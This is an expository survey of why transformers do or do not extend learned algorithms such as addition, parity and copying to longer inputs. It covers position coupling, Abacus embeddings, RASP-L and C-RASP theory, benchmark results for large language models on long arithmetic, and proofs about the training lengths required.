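A one-layer NoPE network can't use even this information when it starts its answer, because the last position receives an average that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The network must begin its answers to 12 + 34 and 43 + 21 with the same digit, although the sums are 46 and 64. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) calculate that such a network can correctly answer at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums.

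### Addition as a repeated local step

Suppose a network adds two n-digit numbers, with all numbers written from the ones digit upwards. To produce each digit of the answer, it needs the matching digit of the second number, which is n + 1 places earlier. This distance is at most 31 places in training on numbers of up to 30 digits, but 201 places for 200-digit numbers.

Writing the answer backwards matters because the leading digit can depend on every column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. If the network starts with the ones digit, each new digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column.

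The network can compute that carry from the previous column's two input digits, a and b, and its answer digit, s. The carry is 1 exactly when a + b > s, because the network subtracts ten from the column's total if there is a carry, and otherwise s is at least a + b. In 653 + 49, the tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0, so there is a carry and the hundreds digit is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. Each step needs only five digits, three from the previous column and two from the current one, however long the numbers are.

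Position coupling gives digits of equal place value the same position number, which helps the network find the five digits it needs for each digit of the sum. Cho and colleagues found that in a trained one-layer network with two heads, one head attended to the two digits of the current column and the other to the three digits that determine the carry. They also proved that a network of this shape can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. With vectors of 37 entries, their construction handles 1,022 digits.

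*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which follow the same idea by numbering each digit from the start of its own number. Both methods begin the numbering at a random value during training, so short sums also train the vectors for high position numbers. Abacus numbering starts anywhere from 1 to 100, so 20-digit numbers train the vectors up to about position 120, and the networks could add numbers of up to about that length.

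| Method | Training range | Test | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | Sums of up to 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% |
| Position coupling | Sums of up to 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% |
| Position coupling | Sums of up to 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 95% |
| Two-level coupling with written running totals | Up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90% |
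| Three-level coupling with written steps | Products of numbers of up to 10 digits | 20 digits × 15 digits | At least 78.5% |

These results make two earlier findings mainly of historical interest for addition, where NoPE falls far short of coupling. Anil and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were not much better at length generalization, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found in 2023 that NoPE could match common encodings on some tasks.

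Untrained position vectors are only part of the problem. Cho and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary absolute positions that started at a random number, so the high position vectors were trained too, but these networks still generalized poorly. Marking matching digits with letters in the text helped up to about 50 digits, but accuracy was zero at 70 digits and above. Networks generalized well when they were shown directly which digits belong together.

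Even with coupling, six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones on longer inputs, although they can express everything a one-layer network can. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper networks learned shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

### Writing out intermediate steps

When a network adds a list of numbers, the number of digits in each column grows with the list. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, therefore have the network write a running total after each number, so that each step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, with the digits reversed. One set of position numbers marks place value and another marks which number in the list comes next. The format alone was not enough. Networks trained with the same written totals on up to 10 numbers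 of up to 10 digits, but with no position encoding (NoPE) or with FIRE, a relative encoding that learns a smooth function of distance, failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

Parity shows the same pattern. When networks answered directly, their accuracy fell to chance just beyond the training length. When they wrote the running parity after each bit, NoPE and FIRE networks worked on inputs of up to about 35 bits, and adding position coupling extended the range to 100 bits.

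Writing out intermediate steps, or chain of thought, also lifts the limit of fixed depth, because the network runs all its layers again for each token it writes. For the S5 problem, the network can write the current arrangement of the five objects after each move, so each step only has to combine one arrangement with one move. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, transformers can solve every problem in NC1.

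That result is about expressivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a result about learnability. It proves that gradient descent can find a step-by-step procedure for tracking a changing state, and that for some tasks the procedure extends to much longer inputs. The proof covers a one-layer transformer without position encoding (NoPE), trained on examples that include every intermediate state. Each instruction in the task names the variables it links, so the network can find the next instruction by its content rather than its position.

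How far the procedure extends depends on the task. For any two arrangements of five objects, exactly one move turns the first into the second, so a network that tracks the whole arrangement must read the right move. In tasks like this, training concentrates attention sharply on that move, and the procedure extends to lengths of about dᶜ, where d is the longest input the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the network tracks only one object, 24 of the 120 possible moves take that object from one given place to another, so the network can read the wrong move and still give the right answer. Attention is then less concentrated, and the procedure extends only to a constant multiple of the training length. In this theory, dispersion of attention limits the range even when position plays no role.

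Recursive self-training can extend that range. The network solves problems twice as long as those it trained on, trains on its own written solutions, and repeats. At stage k it trains on length 2ᵏ and learns to solve length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so it reaches length d in about log₂ d stages. This works only if the network is already reliable at each new length before it trains on its own solutions of that length, and Huang and colleagues prove that this holds for their setting. In their experiments, several rounds brought the harder task up to the level of the easier one.

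### Looped layers and related tasks

Looped transformers apply the same layers for several rounds without writing tokens in between. When McLeish and colleagues trained networks with NoPE or FIRE on sums of up to 40 digits, one layer applied 16 times worked on longer sums than 16 separate layers did, with about a tenth of the parameters. With Abacus embeddings and training on 20 digits, looping and feeding the input back in at each layer raised accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%. The gain may come from forcing every round to use the same rule. It didn't come from giving longer inputs more rounds, because the comparisons kept the total depth at 16.

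Length generalization can also transfer from one task to another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two simpler tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits, which were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but the best networks trained on all three tasks could add numbers of about 32 digits.

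Cai and colleagues tested whether the longer tasks helped by making the new positions familiar, as the engineers' view might suggest. They used a control task in which the network only copied the first of two long numbers. This didn't help, so the longer task has to involve related computations as well as longer inputs. Networks that transferred well also tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks. However, results varied widely with the starting weights, and transfer was weak when one task's training length was more than about twice the other's.

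Pretraining on ordinary text and code has a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of a 360-million-parameter language model on short sums, and the versions with more pretraining generalized better to longer ones. The model could hardly do such sums before fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned reusable parts of the computation during pretraining, such as ways to match tokens, rather than addition itself.

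### Long arithmetic in current models

Large language models make some of the same mistakes with the layout of numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models released up to 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model that worked without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most of GPT-5's errors were consistent with shifting one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which suggests that the input format caused some of the errors.

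Other errors had little to do with positions. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10. These mistakes looked independent of one another, so longer sums give the model more chances to make one even if it always finds the right digits.

Newer models that reason before answering can solve much longer problems. In October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models on 220 problems in plain prompts, with 20 at each length, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer. The table shows how many they got exactly right at some of these lengths.

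| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

Each model had one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Most errors by the open-weight models came from running out of tokens, so they are weak evidence of whether the models had the right procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were complete answers that looked just like its correct ones.

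Written reasoning makes a large difference to arithmetic accuracy. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models got over 90% of three-digit products right without it, but the frontier models of the time could not do five-digit products. Code execution also helps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually added numbers with a short script, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

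A model that uses tools still has to keep track of a long procedure. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a 64-round scrambling function, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model only had to call them in order and carry four numbers from call to call. With one provider, it got 21 of 34 completed runs right, but another 71 runs never produced an answer. The success rate fell sharply when the provider's software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input. Several failed runs skipped from round 39 to round 48.

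Other models also tend to stop early. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compared procedures of 5 and 95 steps, and in the worst case the share of answers with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. The number of steps a model can manage depends on the kind of step. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), the strongest models could track positions on a grid or follow pointers for 50 steps some of the time, but the best model's success rate at chaining comparisons fell to half after about five steps. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed incorrect reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model followed the right procedure, even when it writes out its steps.

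### What a repair adds to the network

Each successful fix for arithmetic builds knowledge of the task into the input. Position coupling requires someone to know which digits belong together, and written steps give the procedure explicitly. Cho and colleagues limit their method to tasks whose structure is already known and leave finding such structure automatically to future work.

A position encoding that improves one task can also make another worse. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings gave 68.6% accuracy and FIRE 55.3%. When the list grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus gave 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. Abacus embeddings mark places within a number, which doesn't help the network locate items in a longer list. Altabaa and colleagues likewise found that different tasks needed different encodings,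 and none of the nine they tried made binary addition work on longer inputs. Lin and colleagues found that encodings which improved length generalization weakened their networks' ability to handle other changes in the data.

Success after a repair is weak evidence that the original network had the algorithm, because position coupling, Abacus embeddings and written steps all change the training and so produce a different network, which may have learned a different procedure. A fairer test would keep the trained weights and change only the position signal, much as running a network at zero temperature tests for dispersion. Methods that rescale rotary angles on long inputs come closest to this. Lin and colleagues tried one such method, Dynamic YaRN, which worked well on longer inputs for linear functions but not for majority votes over a few chosen bits. An unfamiliar range of angles was therefore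 not the only obstacle in the majority task.

Mohsenvand's own repair goes furthest in removing the problem of position. A conventional program lays out the sum on a grid and shows a small language model three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program moves to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible views, and Mohsenvand trained the model until it got all of them right. Each step depends only on its view, so the model's steps are correct at every length, provided the program is correct. If the model can also read earlier steps, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee this. A model with an attention head whose influence grows with the amount of text could pass every test up to some length and make an error just beyond it.

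The repaired model solved all 220 problems. Before this training, it got only 12 of the 2,446 views right, all of which only required copying a digit, so it had to learn almost every step of the arithmetic during the repair.

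## The view that transformers extend exactly the short programs

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture on two tasks. Those trained to name the most frequent symbol in strings of at most 10 symbols still got about half of all 60-symbol strings right, but those trained on parity did no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than any in training. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the difference, because training shifted the inputs at random and so covered every position in both cases. Zhou and colleagues propose that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs when a short program, in a language matched to the architecture, solves the task at every length.

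### RASP and the RASP-L conjecture

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the language, RASP, in 2021. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some lines change each element separately, like a feed-forward network. Others imitate an attention head by selecting, for each position, the positions that pass a yes-or-no test and averaging their values. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

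RASP allows programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn, so Zhou and colleagues restricted it. In their version, RASP-L, all numbers are 8-bit integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving a position number, which may need different positional vectors for inputs of length 20 and 50.

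The conjecture is that a transformer tends to work on inputs longer than those it was trained on if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the solution must be simple to write in RASP-L, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data. The reasoning is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, so the network works on longer inputs if that program does.

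In one task, for example, the network receives two numbers and must count from the first to the second. The program finds both numbers in the prompt, then writes the first if it has written nothing yet, stops if it has just written the second, and otherwise writes the last number plus one, so none of its steps depend on the length of the count. Networks trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100, but networks trained on counts of a single length did not extend at all.

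| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Training length | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
| Most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | About 50% at 60 |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 or more | Strong at 50 |
| Copying with repeats | No | Various | Fails |
| Addition, parity | No | Various | Chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

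Zhou and colleagues chose these tasks by hand, and earlier work had already shown how transformers perform on several of them. Their better evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program can solve it, or no longer can. When they added markers to the digits and reversed the answer, addition extended to longer numbers, even for sums with the longest possible chain of carries. With the digits in the usual order, which requires a much longer program, addition extended to such sums only after they balanced the training data to include many long chains. Writing out steps helped with parity but, as they had predicted, lowered accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol, because no short program produces those steps.

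Another experiment tested the preference for short programs directly. Networks were trained to detect whether all 20 bits of a string were 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. A rule that ignores those five bits fits the training data perfectly, and a rival theory, that transformers learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, predicts that they will learn this rule. The shortest RASP-L program instead searches the whole string for a 0. The trained transformer matched the short program, correctly classifying every test string whose only 0 was among the last five bits.

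*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that large networks with random starting weights tend to mix many computations together, so a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn. The conjecture is also hard to refute because Zhou and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, and finding the shortest one is probably intractable. RASP-L isn't defined formally enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program, either.

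### Majority and Dyck-1 in C-RASP

*Counting Like Transformers* introduced C-RASP, which is precise enough for such proofs. Each line of a program gives every position *i* either a yes-or-no value or a whole number. A line can check which symbol is at *i*, combine earlier yes-or-no values with "and" and "not", or count the positions up to *i* where an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract or compare counts, or choose between two counts depending on a yes-or-no value. The program's answer is the value of its last line at the last position.

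Majority takes three lines:

1. ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1
2. zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0
3. answer(i) = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)

Dyck-1 takes seven, because a balanced string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and must never close a bracket before opening it:

1. open(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold "("
2. close(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold ")"
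3. violation(i) = open(i) < close(i)
4. violations(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where violation(j) is true
5. matched(i) = violations(i) is 0
6. balanced(i) = open(i) equals close(i)
7. answer(i) = matched(i) and balanced(i)

On the string ) ( the counts come out equal, but the program still answers no because of the violation at the third bracket:

| Line | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
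| open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| close | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation | no | no | yes | no |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| matched | yes | yes | no | no |
| balanced | no | yes | no | yes |
| answer | no | yes | no | no |

A counting line becomes a head with uniform attention. The input begins with an extra start token, so at position *i* the head attends to *i* + 1 tokens and gives each a weight of 1/(*i* + 1). If the value is 1 wherever the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, including at the start token, the head outputs the count divided by *i* + 1. For the input 1 0 1 1 0, the output at the last position is 3/6 when counting ones and 2/6 when counting zeros.

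Both fractions have the same denominator, so the feed-forward network can compare the counts without recovering them, by subtracting one fraction from the other and checking the sign. Majority therefore needs one layer, while Dyck-1 needs two because line 4 counts something that the network can work out only after the first two counts.

### Why parity and repeated copying have no program

On a string of *i* 1s, every basic count is either *i* or 0. A comparison between sums of these counts, such as 2*i* − 3 ≥ *i* + 5, changes truth value at most once as the string grows. Once all these comparisons have stopped changing, any count built on them also grows by a constant amount per symbol, so the comparisons in the next layer eventually stop changing too. Every C-RASP program therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, whereas parity alternates with each added 1.

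In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues added two kinds of position test to C-RASP. Periodic tests check the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, and local tests look a fixed distance back, for example at the previous token. A program can now tell whether a string of 1s has even length by checking whether its last position is even.

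Even with positional tests, these programs cannot compute parity on general inputs. Suppose each 1 is in the middle of a long block of 0s, and all blocks have the same length. With a suitable block length, every 1 has the same remainder in every periodic test, and no local test at one 1 can reach another. The positional tests then give no information about how many 1s there are, so a program for parity could be rewritten to decide whether an input's length is even without any positional tests, which is impossible.

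For copying, Huang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much information can pass from the first half of a text to the second. In the networks they study, the keys in the first half fall into a bounded number of groups, however long the text is. The second half needs only the number of tokens in each group and the sum of their values. For a first half of N tokens, this takes about C · log₂ N bits, where the constant C depends on the network. If C were 20, this would be about 133 bits at N = 100 and 199 bits at N = 1,000. A binary string of 1,000 symbols contains 1,000 bits of information. Many different strings would therefore produce the same summary, and the network couldn't copy them all correctly.

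The same bound rules out addition, since adding zero to a number means copying it, and Dyck-2, where the closing brackets must mirror the opening ones. It doesn't rule out copying strings without repeated symbols, because a simple lookup is enough. With a fixed alphabet, such strings can't be longer than the number of symbols in the alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) discusses a later extension, C\*-RASP, that allows the alphabet to grow.

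### The idealized learner

Huang and colleagues' main theorem is about what a learner finds rather than what the weights could express. For each context size n, an idealized learner considers all transformers that give the right answer on every input up to length n/2. From these it picks one whose complexity R is within 1/n of the lowest possible. R, the regularizer, adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits per parameter, the ranks of the value matrices, the sizes of the weight matrices and vectors, and one more term:

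Σ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|², summed over all layers, heads and positions j.

Here pⱼ is the vector for position j, and K and Q are a head's key and query matrices. Each product is the part of an attention score that comes from distance alone. With fixed precision, a nonzero product can't be arbitrarily small, so a network with bounded R has nonzero products at only a bounded number of distances. It can use position to attend to the previous token, but not to the token halfway back, because that distance grows with the length of the input.

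By the theorem, if a task has a program in the extended C-RASP, there is some length N₀ such that for every context size m > N₀, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length m, although the learner checked only inputs up to half that length. The task is therefore identifiable in the limit, meaning that with enough data the learner's choice becomes correct and stays correct, even if nobody can tell when that has happened.

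The proof works because the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. A C-RASP program gives a solution whose R stays below some bound at every context size. Infinitely many networks lie below that bound, because R doesn't penalize width, but they implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the learner has checked inputs long enough to include a failure of each, only correct algorithms are left.

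Absolute positional encodings complicate this argument because every new position adds another vector, so no single set of parameters covers all lengths. Huang and colleagues require that the network perform the task correctly wherever the task starts in the context, and that positions affect the network's internal computations only through the distance between them. This lets them describe ever larger networks with one mathematical object, the Limit Transformer, whose positional information is periodic or local. For networks without positional encoding, the same guarantee holds for tasks with a program in the original C-RASP.

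The theorem gives less information about tasks with no program. If no suitable Limit Transformer can solve a task, the learner fails once test inputs are long enough compared with training inputs, but it might still succeed on inputs twice as long as those in training. Huang and colleagues also left open whether Limit Transformers can solve tasks that C-RASP can't express.

### How well the theory predicts

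To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, with inputs of up to 50 tokens. They found programs in the extended C-RASP for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. With absolute positional encodings, the networks extended to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages but failed on the other four. Nine of the 13 also have a program without positional tests, and networks without positional encodings extended on all nine. The results for the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. On copying without repeats, whose program has to look at the previous token, networks extended with absolute encodings but not without positional encodings.

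Older measures of complexity were worse at predicting which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs. One of them, dot-depth, ranks star-free languages by how deeply their definitions nest concatenation. Transformers succeeded on longer inputs for a language of dot-depth 12 but failed for one of dot-depth 2, where membership depends only on whether the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0.

The score of 17 out of 17 reflects performance under the best training settings. Huang and colleagues searched through settings until they found one that worked well up to length 100, so results on inputs beyond the training length influenced the choice. The experiments therefore don't show how often a typical training run extends to longer inputs. Later results at greater lengths agree with theirs. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on regular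 languages at lengths up to 200 stayed accurate up to length 500 on languages in C-RASP and got steadily worse on the others, across random seeds. Zetzsche and colleagues call C-RASP the most predictive account they know of.

### What pretraining changes

These experiments used small networks trained on one task, and pretraining on huge amounts of text might remove such limits. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten tasks. In six, the model sees a list and a query token and must name the token just to the left or right of the query in the list. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. The other four are copying forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens.

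The theory predicts that the first occurrence is easier than the last. A C-RASP program can recognize a first occurrence because the count of earlier ones is zero, but it has no way to find the last one. The theory predicts no difference between left and right, or between forwards and backwards. Six of the ten tasks have C-RASP programs.

Pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models did not follow these predictions when given a few examples in the prompt. They were better at looking right than left at every length from 10 to 50, whatever the prompt. They were also poor at finding the token next to a first occurrence, although that task has a program, and nearly perfect at copying repeated tokens forwards, although that task doesn't have one.

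When models copied longer texts, they failed in the way the theory predicts. The researchers had the models copy randomized Lorem Ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens and examined the copies that were close to the right length. Almost every error began at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph with different tokens after it, so looking up the current token wasn't enough to determine the next one.

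Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Its accuracy was perfect on all six tasks that have a program and dropped on all four that don't. The gap between left and right largely disappeared.

They trace this gap to two kinds of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and reads the token after that copy, while an anti-induction head reads the token before it. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. In the fine-tuned models, removing induction heads eliminated forward copying and left backward copying intact, and removing anti-induction heads did the opposite. Pretraining probably favours induction heads because predicting text requires them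 more often, although the researchers did not examine the pretraining data.

Pretraining thus changed which abilities a prompt could bring out, but not which tasks the model could perform on longer inputs after fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one fairly small model of an old design, and only from training runs whose loss fell to zero. For models trained on very long texts, many practical inputs may fall within the training length, where the theory predicts no failure.

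### Hundreds of generated programs

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tests the conjecture on computer-generated tasks, because hand-picked ones can make a theory look better than it is. A computer combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 different tasks on binary strings, keeping only the shortest program for each. Cheng trained six-layer transformers on 137 of these tasks. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths but almost zero on longer inputs, and Cheng concludes that the conjecture is wrong.

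Some of the networks computed the right output but didn't stop at the right point. Cheng shows this with the task of finding the most frequent symbol. In one version the network writes the symbol once, and in the other it repeats the symbol until the output is as long as the input.

| Version | 41 to 50 symbols | 91 to 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol written once | 98% | 92% |
| Symbol repeated | 0% | 0% |
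| Symbol repeated, with the output length supplied | 93% | 90% |

Cheng estimates that failure to stop accounts for 13% of the cases. Supplying the length helped mainly on tasks with very repetitive outputs. Adding unique marker words to the strings made no difference, although it had helped pretrained models with arithmetic in earlier work.

Defenders of the conjecture can reply that most of these tasks don't meet its conditions. Zhou and colleagues require a short program that computes the next token from the prompt and everything written so far. Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output, which the network has to write one token at a time. The simplest program returns its input unchanged. To do the same, a network that writes the output after reading the input has to copy a binary string with repeats, and the conjecture predicts that it will fail on longer strings. Cheng's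 grammar also lets programs look ahead in the input, and it lets them add or multiply positions like ordinary numbers, which RASP-L forbids.

The failure to stop is harder to explain. If a separator marks where the output begins, a C-RASP program can count the tokens on each side and stop when the counts are equal, so a network with enough training should learn to stop. The thesis's chapter on experiments gives training lengths of 21 to 30, a range so narrow that the networks may have learned a rule tied to those lengths. The discussion chapter, however, gives the training range as strings of up to 20 symbols, so it's unclear which lengths the networks were trained on.

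The thesis therefore shows that a short program for a function is not enough for a transformer to extend it to longer inputs, though this doesn't refute the conjecture. The conjecture's prediction depends on how the task presents its inputs and outputs, so applying it to a new task requires first working out the next-token program for each format.

### From the idealized learner to gradient descent

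The idealized learner checks every input up to a given length, whereas real training uses a sample. There are about 10¹⁵ binary strings of 50 symbols, and the sample covers a tiny fraction of them. The idealized learner also always finds a network of nearly minimal complexity, while gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and can stop at any solution that fits the data.

Standard training doesn't include the regularizer either. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary starting weights have a similar effect, because in wide networks the products between positional vectors tend to start small. This makes the penalty on distant attention plausible, but it doesn't show that training minimizes the rest of R.

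The theorem's assumptions also exclude some other causes of failure. Its transformers multiply attention scores by log n, which counters dispersion, and they round attention scores but otherwise compute activations exactly. In a real network running the Dyck-1 program, a single violation early in a string of 1,000 brackets contributes only about 0.001 to the final average, and later layers must distinguish this from zero. The theorem gives no value for N₀, and no method can compute such a bound for every C-RASP program.

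The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues show how much the difference between the learners can matter. Zhou and colleagues' program for sorting is a single line, yet most networks in one batch learned the procedure that fails on longer lists. All the networks in the batch were trained on lists of a single length, which arguably breaks the conjecture's condition on variety, but the rest of the batch still learned the procedure that extends. The task and the training data alone therefore aren't enough to predict which networks will work on longer lists.

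## How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues proved that their idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program once its training inputs are long enough, but their theorem doesn't give the required length. If a task required inputs of a million tokens, the guarantee wouldn't apply to a network trained on inputs of up to 50. Researchers have since found bounds on the required length for some classes of programs and networks, and have proved that for other classes no algorithm can compute such a bound.

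### Telling two programs apart

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the threshold as the length complexity of the set of all programs up to some size. This is the smallest n such that any two programs in the set that compute different functions disagree on some string of at most n symbols. A learner that has the right answers for every string up to length n can rule out every wrong program in the set. With only shorter strings, two programs that compute different functions may both fit the data, and no learner can tell which is right.

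Strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify a finite automaton with at most c states. Parity takes two states, so the right answers for the seven binary strings of length 0, 1 and 2 are enough to identify it. But this works only if the learner limits itself to automata with at most two states. Transformers can express many other functions that match parity on those seven strings.

For C-RASP, Chen and colleagues begin with one-layer programs that check whether a · (number of 1s) > b · n + d, where n is the length of the string and a, b and d are whole numbers from −T to T. The length complexity of these programs is at most proportional to T². For example, the rules "more than half are 1s" and "more than 51/101 are 1s" give the same answer on every string of up to 100 symbols. They first disagree at length 101, on strings with exactly 51 1s. A network that had learned the second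 rule would therefore pass every test of the first rule up to length 100.

They also study a restricted class of two-layer programs. At every position, each of K heads in the first layer checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a certain fraction. The second layer counts how often each check succeeded and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the input length. The bound for this class is T^O(K). With T = 10 and K = 5, T^K is 100,000, and the exponent may be a multiple of K.

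### Simulating a long input with a short one

Izzo and colleagues work with transformers directly. Suppose two transformers nearly agree on every string of up to N symbols. They must also nearly agree on a longer string x if there is a string z of at most N symbols on which each transformer gives almost the same output as on x. The problem is to find how long z has to be.

One of their results concerns one-layer transformers with limited precision, whose attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length N. On long enough inputs, rounding turns softmax into hard attention:

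1. Before taking exponentials, the computer subtracts the highest score from every score. The top position then has a score of 0, and its exponential is 1.
2. Let g be the smallest possible gap between the top score and any lower one. After scaling, every lower score is at least g · log N below the top, so its exponential is at most exp(−g · log N) = N^(−g).
3. With p bits, numbers no larger than 2^(−p) round to zero. This happens to every lower-scoring position once N^(−g) ≤ 2^(−p), which means N ≥ 2^(p/g).

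From that length on, the head averages the values at the positions tied for the top score. With p = 8, the threshold is 256 tokens if g = 1 and 65,536 tokens if g = 0.5. Halving the gap squares the threshold, as does doubling the number of bits. In bfloat16, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁰, the threshold for a gap of 1 would be near 10⁴⁰ tokens.

Under hard attention, the output depends only on the proportions of different tokens among the tied positions, and a fairly short string can reproduce these approximately. The full bound on N is proportional to the larger of 2^(p/g) and

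L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of a repeating position signal, |Σ| is the number of token types, τ is how far back the head can use relative position, and ε is the allowed error. Doubling the number of token types multiplies this term by 64. The necessary length may be much smaller. Izzo and colleagues note that attention can become hard well before 2^(p/g).

They also bound the average error, but only if short and long strings come from similar distributions. If some tokens appear only in strings longer than the training length, the training data contain no information about them.

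In the experiments with one-layer and two-layer transformers, the error levelled off as the test inputs grew, at a lower value when the training inputs were longer. In one task, the network had to predict the next token from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. The error on this task levelled off at a higher value when there were more token types or the pattern to match was longer, as the theory predicts. The experiments did not test whether the score gap matters as much as the bound suggests.

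### Why no algorithm can compute the threshold for C-RASP

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute an upper limit on the length complexity of C-RASP programs from their size, even for two-layer programs. The length complexity is finite for every size, but it grows faster than any computable function.

Chen and colleagues had shown that if an algorithm could compute such a limit, it could also decide whether any two programs are equivalent, by running both on every string up to that length. Yang and colleagues therefore only need to show that no algorithm can decide equivalence. They prove this for a special case, deciding whether a program is equivalent to one that always answers no.

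They do so by turning equations into programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for which we seek whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The translation takes four steps:

1. Break the equation into parts of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z, adding new variables where necessary.
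2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times a letter occurs in a string. A C-RASP program can check x + y = z by comparing counts.
3. Check a product by requiring a string made of blocks. For 3 · 2 = 6, the string is xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY. At each y, the count of z must exceed the count of Z by the count of x, and at each Y the counts of z and Z must be equal. Each block then has as many z's as there are x's, and there is one block for each y.
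4. Join the strings for all the parts with separators, and check that each variable has the same count in every part.

The resulting program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decided whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string would therefore solve the problem Matiyasevich showed to be unsolvable.

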